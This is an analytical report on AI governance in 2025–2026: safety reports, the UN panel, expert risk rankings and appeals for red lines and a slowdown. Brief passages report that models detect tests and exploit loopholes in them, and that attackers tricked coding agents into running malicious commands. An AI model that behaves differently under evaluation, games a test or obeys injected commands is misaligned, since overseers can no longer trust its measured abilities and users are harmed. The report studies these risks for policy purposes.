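Supporters of the turn in 2025 thought that safety rules would do more harm than good. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance for rejecting regulation that assumes the worst and for favouring innovation without prior permission. A year later, the AEI's *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy* applied the same reasoning to Trump's own plans. It argued that standards engineers develop through experience can adapt as the technology changes, whereas government vetting would protect the companies that already lead. It accepted that powerful AI poses real risks but argued that slowing down does too. RANE added that limits on American models could help Chinese companies win customers abroad.

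The evidence for extreme harm was also weak, in that even Bengio's panel judged in its 2026 report that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. A minister weighing a measurable loss of investment against a disaster that current models could not cause had a respectable reason to put growth first.

The experts reply that strong evidence may come too late to prepare, which is the other half of the evidence dilemma. The events of 2026 support this. The administration had scrapped compulsory reporting because it burdened companies, then pulled a product off the market at short notice, which was a much heavier burden. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Companies can plan for a strict rule more easily than for such interventions.

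Defenders of the administration can answer that it waited for a specific danger and acted on it, rather than regulating many others that might never appear. This is a fair defense for cyberattacks, since a software flaw can usually be fixed after someone finds it, but waiting is a poor approach to a danger that leaves no chance to respond afterwards. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thought the June order had most of the structure a workable system would need and regretted only that it was not mandatory. Making it mandatory would take an act of Congress.

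## Scientific panels and expert rankings of AI risks

American officials acted on Mythos in 2026 because they could check the danger for themselves. For dangers that nobody can demonstrate yet, governments depend on experts. Two international panels now summarise the science for them but do not rank the risks. Researchers have also surveyed hundreds of specialists about which risks are worst, though the resulting rankings rest on estimates that nobody can yet check.

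### How the International AI Safety Report is made

In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio wrote that the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, inspired the assessment that governments commissioned at Bletchley. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, but Bengio and his fellow writers have full discretion over the AI report's content.

The 2026 edition went through four stages:

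1. More than 30 writers from universities, research institutes and think tanks drafted the chapters.
2. Outside specialists read the early drafts.
3. Three groups reviewed the combined draft: experts nominated by governments and international organisations, senior scientific advisers, and reviewers from civil society and industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.
4. The writers considered the comments and used those they thought appropriate.

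The nominees give only technical feedback, so no country can veto a sentence. Those who nominated experts for 2026 include China, India and the EU but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, provide the secretariat.

Because the report is not allowed to recommend policies, governments that disagree about regulation can accept the same description of the problem, but they can also ignore the report, as they did in the Paris summit's final statement.

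Bengio signed both of the 2023 warnings and has ultimate responsibility for a report that is supposed to weigh them neutrally, which leaves him open to a charge of bias. But the report's claims are more cautious than his own, particularly about loss of control. Advisers such as Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, also make it harder to dismiss the report as the work of one camp.

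### Why the evidence arrives late

Bengio and colleagues wrote the report to help governments with the evidence dilemma, which is difficult partly because AI is advancing quickly. One study found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks become three to eight times longer between annual reports.

Tests have also become less informative. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and they exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release, and more of the same tests will not fix this.

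In 2025 several AI companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The companies acted without proof of danger, which was reasonable because the safeguards cost fairly little. A government that stopped development on the same evidence would risk much more. The amount of evidence needed therefore depends on how expensive and reversible the response is, so an assessment that makes no policy recommendations cannot determine how much is enough.

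### What the second edition left out

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. The February 2026 edition dropped all four and concentrated on "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise "at the frontier of AI capabilities". It also added forecasts and scenarios, with contributions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute.

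Bengio gave two reasons for the narrower scope. Rigorous analysis is especially useful at the frontier because uncertainty is high there, and a new UN panel would be looking at the broader concerns. The second reason depended on a panel whose members the UN appointed only in the same month. The definition is also looser than it seems. The report still covers scams and fake intimate images, which are already common, but it dropped environmental harm, even though companies build many of their largest data centres for frontier models.

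In 2023, some people feared that attention to extreme risks would displace attention to present ones. They can fairly cite this edition as an example, though a mild one, because the same governments were setting up another panel to cover what the first had dropped.

### The UN's panel of 40

The UN panel is weakly connected to the warnings of 2023. The General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025. According to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, the idea came directly from the advisory body that António Guterres had promised when a reporter asked about the extinction statement. Ursula von der Leyen had called for such a panel too. But many governments had another motive. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, wanted developing countries to have a fair say in how the world governs AI.

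Guterres recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Bengio also chairs this panel, jointly with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July.

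The central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is that "current safeguards cannot keep pace" with the growth of AI's capabilities. The full text, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), covers seven domains:

- *AI science and trajectories.* Progress has not slowed and may be accelerating.
- *Science, health, education and agriculture.* Purpose-built tools help where local services can support them. In a Turkish trial, pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice but underperformed in a later assessment. A tutoring system that gave hints reduced this problem.
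- *The economy.* Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect.
- *Security, systems and the environment.* Attackers tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.
- *Human rights, information and democracy.* Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and their false claims persuaded people as well as their true ones.
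- *Culture, autonomy and child safety.* Software translating into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".
- *Management and governance.* Policymakers have more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI but rarely measure whether they work.

The panel covers bias, privacy and environmental harm, as Bengio had said it would. The resolution that created the panel excludes military AI from its scope. The panel can publish short briefs between annual reports, and issued one in September 2026.

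Bengio's summary at the launch was darker than most of this list. Le Poidevin quoted him as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users. This statement describes a gap in knowledge and gives no probability of harm. It supports the demand that developers show their systems are safe, but it does not help a finance minister decide whether to spend more on AI than on pandemics, since science cannot guarantee that pandemics won't happen either. The panel lists the extent of the danger from AI-assisted biological attacks among the questions it cannot yet answer confidently.

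### Objections to the UN panel

The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue, a related forum for governments, a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She feared an attempt to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. The panel has no power to regulate. Her objection fits the Dialogue slightly better, though the Dialogue produces only discussion.

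The panel's independence is a harder problem. Ukraine abstained from the vote because the Russian nominee reportedly had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank. Britain supported the panel but urged its members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. A week after the report came out, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues published a critique titled *The UN scientific panel on AI's preliminary report does not establish its independence*.

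Panel members have promised not to take instructions from governments or anyone else. They said they broadly agree with the report but did not each endorse every point, so readers cannot tell which members doubted which points. The funding is public and comes from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

The panel also strays from its rule against prescribing policy. Its co-chairs declined to make recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Yet the report says that AI agents represent a change that "demands action", calls platforms for talks between developers and governments "critical", and describes a UN-based platform as a promising option. Many experts would agree with these statements, but they are policy advice, and the last one favours the UN, which set up the panel.

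Some of the text shows signs of haste. The summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the body gives roughly 60% compared with 1940, and only for the United States. This error is harmless, but mistakes in a summary matter more because it is the part ministers read.

The two international reports do not independently confirm each other. They share a chair, and two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, advised on the 2026 safety report. The panel took its account of the evidence dilemma from the safety report and repeatedly cites that report on deception and control.

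### What governments did with the report in Geneva

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. CUTS International's *CUTS Daily Bulletin # 01* (2026) called the presentation of the panel's report the main policy event of the first day.

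The governments' priorities differed from the panel's central warning. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that more than 1,500 written submissions came in beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries develop and manage AI themselves) first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

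The co-chairs' summary has a similar emphasis. Its list of four areas of emerging agreement, in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, starts with AI's promise for development, followed by the gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills. These concerns are legitimate. The panel found that the US has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters and China has 15%. A country with almost no computing power can do little about how companies train frontier models, but it can educate its own engineers.

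The report had some effect on the conversation. People at a later Brookings discussion told Tanner and colleagues that it gave the UN a diagnosis that went beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the Geneva talks abstract. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

### A ranking by 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried to rank the risks, which neither panel does. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The aim is to learn from disagreement without letting the most senior expert decide the outcome.

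The study had three rounds, from September to November 2025. It began with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round. They considered 24 risks, which an earlier project had condensed from 1,725 entries in 74 lists. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause in the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies continue existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

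The five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual were:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception, weapons design or self-copying | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads to unsafe releases | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
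| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With mitigation, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks; power centralisation; environmental harm; and inequality and unemployment. Every risk stayed at 5% or more. These figures can't be added together, because one disaster could involve several of the risks.

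The experts also judged users and the public the most vulnerable, and gave governments and developers of general-purpose AI the most responsibility for acting. Saeri and colleagues point out that developers have a weak incentive to be careful, because other people suffer most of the harm while a company that slows down bears the cost itself.

### Same average, different danger

Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same average severity, 3.49, but different chances of catastrophe. To find the average, one multiplies each level by its share of the points and adds the results. Subtracting the catastrophic part shows how bad the experts expect things to be if no catastrophe happens:

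dangerous capabilities: (3.49 − 5 × 0.215) ÷ 0.785 ≈ 3.08

competitive dynamics: (3.49 − 5 × 0.166) ÷ 0.834 ≈ 3.19

The experts think a race between developers is less likely than dangerous capabilities to end in catastrophe, but slightly more harmful otherwise. The average doesn't show this because it treats every step on the scale as equal, although the step from level 1 to level 2 is from minor injuries to serious ones, and the step from level 4 to level 5 passes a million deaths. A government that most wants to avoid losses it could never recover from should rank dangerous capabilities higher, even though the two risks rank equally by average.

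The difference is also uncertain, because the 95% intervals overlap considerably, running from 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and from 12.0% to 21.6% for competitive dynamics. Different sets of experts rated the two risks. Of the 272 experts, 120 claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities and 68 in competitive dynamics.

### How far to trust the numbers

The survey's participants volunteered, so they probably worry about AI risk more than most AI specialists do, and each rated the risks closest to their own work. Of those whose region is known, 79% were from Europe or North America. Only nine participants worked for frontier AI companies. Environmental harm is among the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigation, but only 34 people claimed expertise in it. The survey also overlaps with the panels, since at least six writers of the 2026 safety report took part.

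When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, the order changed. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, followed by power centralisation, and competitive dynamics was not in the top five. Only 26.8% of the experts chose the top concern, so the field has no agreed first priority.

The definition of catastrophe is the study's biggest weakness. A risk qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to things like democracy or privacy. Treating the first two thresholds as equivalent values a life at $100,000. American regulators commonly use more than $10 million, over a hundred times as much. An expert who put the chance of catastrophe from false information at 12.8% might have been imagining mass death, an expensive financial panic or a society that can no longer agree on facts.

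Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not match and that their percentages represent "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Yet they also argue that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. That argument requires percentages that can be treated as real frequencies, such as the failure rates engineers estimate for dams. Forecasting tournaments produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, and much of the gap is due to their defining catastrophe as 800 million deaths.

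The benefit of mitigation is uncertain too, because the researchers never specified the measures. One expert may have imagined a reporting rule and another a licensing system. The drop from 21.5% to 12% shows that experts think the risk from dangerous capabilities can be reduced, but a government cannot use it to choose between policies. The study is best used as a rough ranking of risks, and as evidence that specialists consider several social risks as serious as the technical ones.

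### Surveys about extinction

Earlier surveys mostly covered AI as a whole. The largest, now mainly of historical interest, is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In late 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

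The survey's estimates also depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked other participants about the same outcome caused by humans losing control of AI, the median was higher, at 10%. The two medians are inconsistent, because an outcome cannot be more likely through one cause than through all causes combined. Mentioning loss of control probably raised the estimates by bringing a vivid story to mind. The survey still supports the finding that many AI researchers take extinction seriously, but the exact percentage is unreliable.

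Professional forecasters are more sceptical. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, while "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, put it at 0.38%. People who are good at predicting elections and wars may not be as good at predicting the effects of a technology without precedent, while specialists may have chosen their field because they were already worried about the danger.

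Discussion alone does not seem to resolve the disagreement. A later project had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics study each other's arguments for weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still around 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. They disagreed less about what would happen in the next few years than about how the world works, including how quickly societies adapt and how much evidence an unusual claim needs. New test results may therefore change fewer minds than scientists hope.

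Unfamiliarity with the arguments is another possible cause. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument about power-seeking that Thorstad criticises. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas. People who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, so this doesn't show that learning about these ideas would have made the others more worried.

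### AI among all the other risks

The World Economic Forum asks more than 1,300 experts and leaders each year to rank risks of all kinds. In its January 2026 edition, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over the next two years but fifth over the next ten. Misinformation, which AI can make worse, was listed separately and ranked second over two years. Governments could cite the survey either to give AI a low priority in the short term or to make it a high priority in long-term planning.

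Britain's national risk register scores sudden emergencies, such as floods and cyberattacks, by likelihood and impact. Since 2023 it has treated AI as a "chronic" risk, like climate change or antibiotic resistance, which the government analyses separately and does not place on the same chart. This approach suits the slow weakening of institutions fairly well but is a poor fit for an AI-assisted attack that stops payments for several days, though the register covers some of those dangers under cyberattacks. China, by contrast, includes AI security incidents in its national emergency plan.

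The lists agree most on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which are all on the EU Code's compulsory list. The Delphi experts gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe even after mitigation, and three of these are not on the compulsory list: power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Developers can do little about most of these three by changing a model, which is a fair reason to leave them out of a code for developers. As a result, the clearest legal duties partly reflect which risks are easiest to assign to a company.

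The Delphi figures in the table are chances of catastrophe by 2030. "If identified" means that a developer must assess the risk only if it finds that its model poses that risk.

| Risk | Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | UN panel | Delphi study | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes, outside military use; extent poorly understood | 21%, combined with cyberattacks; 12% with mitigation | Always |
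| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Included in the figure above | Always |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | About 17% for misalignment; 9% with mitigation | Always |
| Manipulation | Yes | Yes | At least 5% with mitigation | Always |
| Jobs and inequality | Jobs | Yes | 11% with mitigation | If identified |
| Human autonomy | Yes | Yes | At least 5% with mitigation | If identified |
| Concentration of power | No separate chapter | Yes | 18%; 11% with mitigation | If identified |
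| Environmental harm | Dropped after 2025 | Yes | 12% with mitigation | If identified |
| Bias | Dropped after 2025 | Yes | At least 5% with mitigation | If identified |
| Privacy | Dropped after 2025 | Yes | At least 5% with mitigation | If identified |

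## Calls for red lines, a ban on superintelligence and a slower pace, September 2025 to July 2026

Neither international panel has a mandate to recommend policies. Between September 2025 and July 2026, many others recommended AI policies to governments, including former presidents, trade unions, the Pope and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies. Most wanted red lines, a ban on superintelligence until certain conditions are met, or the means to slow frontier development if it becomes too dangerous.

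### Red lines by the end of 2026

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's annual session. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on bans that would be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have now signed, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* noted that AI companies were reluctant to support binding rules, but some of their senior staff signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, signed as an organisation.

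The organisers do not endorse any particular red line, but their examples cover both what people do with AI, such as giving it the authority to launch nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance, and what AI systems can do, such as copying themselves without human permission. Leaving the list open made the call easier to sign, as vague wording had done for the extinction statement in 2023, but it also left governments with no text to accept or reject.

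The organisers suggested that countries could endorse initial red lines at the Delhi summit in February 2026 and agree a clear list in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, either the UN General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would open them. Even if all this had gone to plan, treaty talks would only have been starting by the call's deadline for an agreement with enforcement already in place.

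### A ban with two conditions

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. The ban had no time limit, whereas the 2023 letter had called for a pause of at least six months. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatures.

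*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), an institute press release, lists signatories with widely differing politics. They include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Hinton, Bengio, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry also signed.

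The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark claimed, based on the 5% figure, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because someone can want the industry regulated and still want America to develop superintelligence first.

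### Unions, former leaders and the Pope

The institute then took the demand to a wider coalition, which met in New Orleans in January 2026 and published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) on 4 March. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) names the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders among the declaration's supporters. Signatories agree only with the "spirit" of its 33 principles, which range from off-switches for powerful systems to criminal penalties for executives whose products cause catastrophic harm.

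One of the principles repeats the ban on superintelligence but loosens its condition. The October version required scientists to agree that development "will be done" safely, while the March version requires them to agree only that it "can be done" safely. This is easier to meet, because scientists might know how to build such a system safely and still doubt that a company in a race would do so.

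Later that month The Elders, a group of former national leaders and other senior figures, published *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), a declaration with 16 signatories, including five former presidents or prime ministers. The signatories rejected the idea that companies can regulate themselves and wanted "AI safety" to include social, political and economic effects. They did not propose a particular rule, so demands were not becoming steadily more precise. Bengio and Stuart Russell had signed all four appeals, so the appeals were less independent than their number suggests.

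Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical (a formal letter of church teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 25 May 2026. McElwee, reporting for Reuters, described it as a call for international regulation to slow AI development. Leo argued that private companies with more resources than many governments now drive the technology, which makes it harder to direct towards the common good. AP's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (2026) reported that he wanted developers to put the common good before profit. Although an encyclical can't bind governments, it can reach many people who would never read an open letter about AI.

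### Economists and Nobel laureates

On 13 July four researchers, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham, released a short statement on AI and the economy. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The signatories said that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They called for research on the economics of such a change and for incentives and institutions to steer it, but did not propose a specific tax, benefit or law.

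Korinek was on leave at Anthropic at the time, and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, so some signatories had a stake in the claim that AI will be revolutionary. The signature of Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is more persuasive. Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *‘We are driving in the fog’* that Acemoglu has called much of the talk about AI and productivity "brainless", but recent advances have made him more worried about near-term disruption.

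Another group of Nobel laureates met from 14 to 16 July to discuss AI and nuclear war. The Vatican hosted the first two days at the Pope's summer residence, and participants signed a declaration in Rome on the third (CADE, 2026, *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI*). International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War was one of the two groups that initiated the meeting (Peace and Health Blog, 2026, *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons*). The roughly 200 participants included staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*).

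The Rome Declaration, published as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), calls for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command systems. This is a red line, but the word "reckless" would let each nuclear power claim that its own integration was careful. Participants also wanted verification and evaluations that would make a coordinated slowdown possible. They said that no organisation should start fully automated recursive self-improvement without the means to monitor and, if necessary, halt it.

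### The employees' letter

On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. On 28 July, employees of competing AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They feared that once AI systems did most AI research, progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody had the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

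SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day. Of these, 267 were anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved that evening by akrolsmir in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Dario Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist signed. So did Dean Ball, who had criticized California's SB 1047 but praised the restraint of its successor, and who now worked at OpenAI. He wrote that failing to plan how to slow down would be "negligent".

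The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces a count of 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, or about 10%, 3% and 2% of the staff each company had on LinkedIn. The letter therefore shows that many senior people were worried, but not what most employees thought. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, but this committed them to little because the letter did not ask any company to change its plans.

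The table lists the dangers in the order in which each text names them, except for the encyclical, where it follows Reuters' summary.

| Appeal | First danger | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Engineered pandemics | An enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026 |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | People becoming economically obsolete and losing power | A ban until both conditions are met |
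| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | AI replacing people as creators, counsellors and carers | 33 principles, including the ban |
| The Elders, March 2026 | Armies putting commercial AI into weapons too early | Urgent regulation and more inclusive global talks |
| *Magnifica Humanitas*, May 2026 | Misinformation and war | International regulation to slow down development |
| We Must Act Now, July 2026 | Large-scale job loss | Research, incentives, guardrails and institutions |
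| Rome Declaration, July 2026 | Too little time for human judgement in a nuclear crisis | A treaty on nuclear command and the means for a coordinated slowdown |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Progress beyond human understanding or control | US support for building tools to pace development |

None of the texts lists human extinction as the first danger. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, another post by Mowshowitz, shows that the preamble to the Statement on Superintelligence starts its list of dangers with the economy and ends it with extinction. In 2023 the heads of the leading labs had signed a statement that was only about extinction. The longer lists of dangers probably helped to attract unions and churches, which have members to protect from more ordinary harms.

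### What inspectors would have to check

Red lines do not restrict most of the technology. The campaign's organisers imagine national regulators licensing and auditing advanced systems and punishing violations, while an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency independently checks companies and countries.

How well this could work depends on the red line. Police can recognise an illegal image of a child, but no nuclear power is likely to let a foreign inspector examine its command system to confirm that a person makes the launch decision. Red lines on what a model is able to do require tests, which can't reliably prove that a model lacks an ability.

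Some proposed red lines would also shift with circumstances. One of the campaign's examples is the uncontrolled release of AI that finds and exploits software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. Whether a model crosses that line could depend on how quickly hospitals and banks install updates. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners in April, which the ban would presumably have allowed because it covers only uncontrolled releases.

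A conditional prohibition bans a whole technology and sets out in advance what would lift the ban. Drug regulation works roughly this way, because a company can't sell a new drug until a regulator accepts the evidence that it is safe and effective. A ban on superintelligence would first require someone to make sure that nobody was developing it. Inspectors couldn't wait until it existed, and nobody knows beforehand which training run would produce it, so they would need a stand-in such as training compute, which would have all the weaknesses of the EU's threshold.

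The statement sets two conditions but names no body to declare a scientific consensus and gives no measure of public support. The UN's scientific panel could perhaps report on expert opinion, but public support is harder to judge because it isn't clear whose support counts. Americans might approve of superintelligence while Indians rejected it, though it would affect both.

Pacing means changing the speed of all the leading developers at once. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance that could be used to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Training compute is the easiest thing to verify because large training runs need large data centres, but limiting it would leave much of the progress untouched. If inspectors froze the computation each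 company could use for training, better algorithms would still make the best models' effective computation grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, at the rate Bengio, Hinton and colleagues estimated in 2023.

AI systems that do research could raise that rate further by finding better algorithms. Inspectors would therefore need to know how much research a company has automated and how much this has sped up its progress, both of which outsiders can barely see.

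Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI and signed the letter, suggested starting with rules that make companies disclose their frontier training, their internal use of models and their pace of progress. His colleague Geoff Penington pointed out that competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. That gives the companies another reason to want a government involved.

### Objections and replies

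Supporters of a ban on superintelligence define the term in two ways, a discrepancy that critics can point out. The institute's press release describes AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks", while the statement's preamble describes AI that can significantly outperform them at "essentially all" such tasks. A system that was better than anyone at mathematics, programming and law, but worse than a good manager at running a hospital, might meet only the first definition.

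Stuart Russell replied that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures from an industry whose own members say their technology has a significant chance of causing extinction. This is a good argument for strict rules, but developers would still need to know when the rules start to apply. Regulators could begin with the companies that say they are trying to build superintelligence, though those companies could stop saying so.

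Many people also fear that a ban or a slowdown would help whoever ignored it, and Americans usually have China in mind. Amodei shares some of this fear. Willison (2026) notes that shortly before the employees' letter appeared, Amodei had again warned about authoritarian governments building models more powerful than American ones. The red-lines organisers answer that rivals signed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons during the Cold War. The biological weapons treaty is a poor example, because it had no inspectors and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which they also cite, is a better model because it has a verification body, which has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles.

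The organisers also mention the landmine treaty, which succeeded without the largest military powers. A frontier AI treaty without the US and China would achieve little, since they have about 90% of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters. But this concentration makes an agreement simpler, and Ball thought those two countries would be enough to begin with.

Another complaint is that job loss deserves more attention than extinction. Economists can measure job loss, although they disagree about what their measures capture. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), quoting the newsletter Platformer, cites a survey of 16 leading economists from a month before the July statement. Eight expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of how exposed jobs are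 to AI and found that the measures differed most for jobs that people usually consider at risk, such as telemarketing and tax preparation.

In August the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, found a 19% employment gap for young workers but no widespread displacement. The gap is a serious problem for people starting their careers, but still far from the upheaval the economists said could come.

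Campaigners reply that people don't have to choose between worrying about jobs and worrying about safety, and their own lists of dangers include both. Korinek said that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, whereas AI "may give us only a few years". A slower pace would give workers time to retrain and researchers time to make systems safe. However, a government that expects only job losses could spend on retraining and benefits without slowing AI development.

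Some opponents think it is too early for any of these measures. Improve the News' *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development* (2026) summarises an argument that a pause would make AI more dangerous, because people learn to defend against misuse by working with real systems. In their letter, the employees largely avoid this objection by asking only for preparation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

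Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute saw this as the problem with the letter. Comparing AI to a bridge, he wrote that if experts were arguing over whether the bridge had a 2% or 90% chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security breaches to the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought the drafters were right to use it, because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures.

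### What governments had taken up by the end of July 2026

By the end of July 2026, no government had banned the development of superintelligence or agreed to pace AI research. The employees had made their request only three days earlier. The June executive order already gave American officials early access to some new models, and the signatories wanted to build on that work, but the order included no way to slow developers down.

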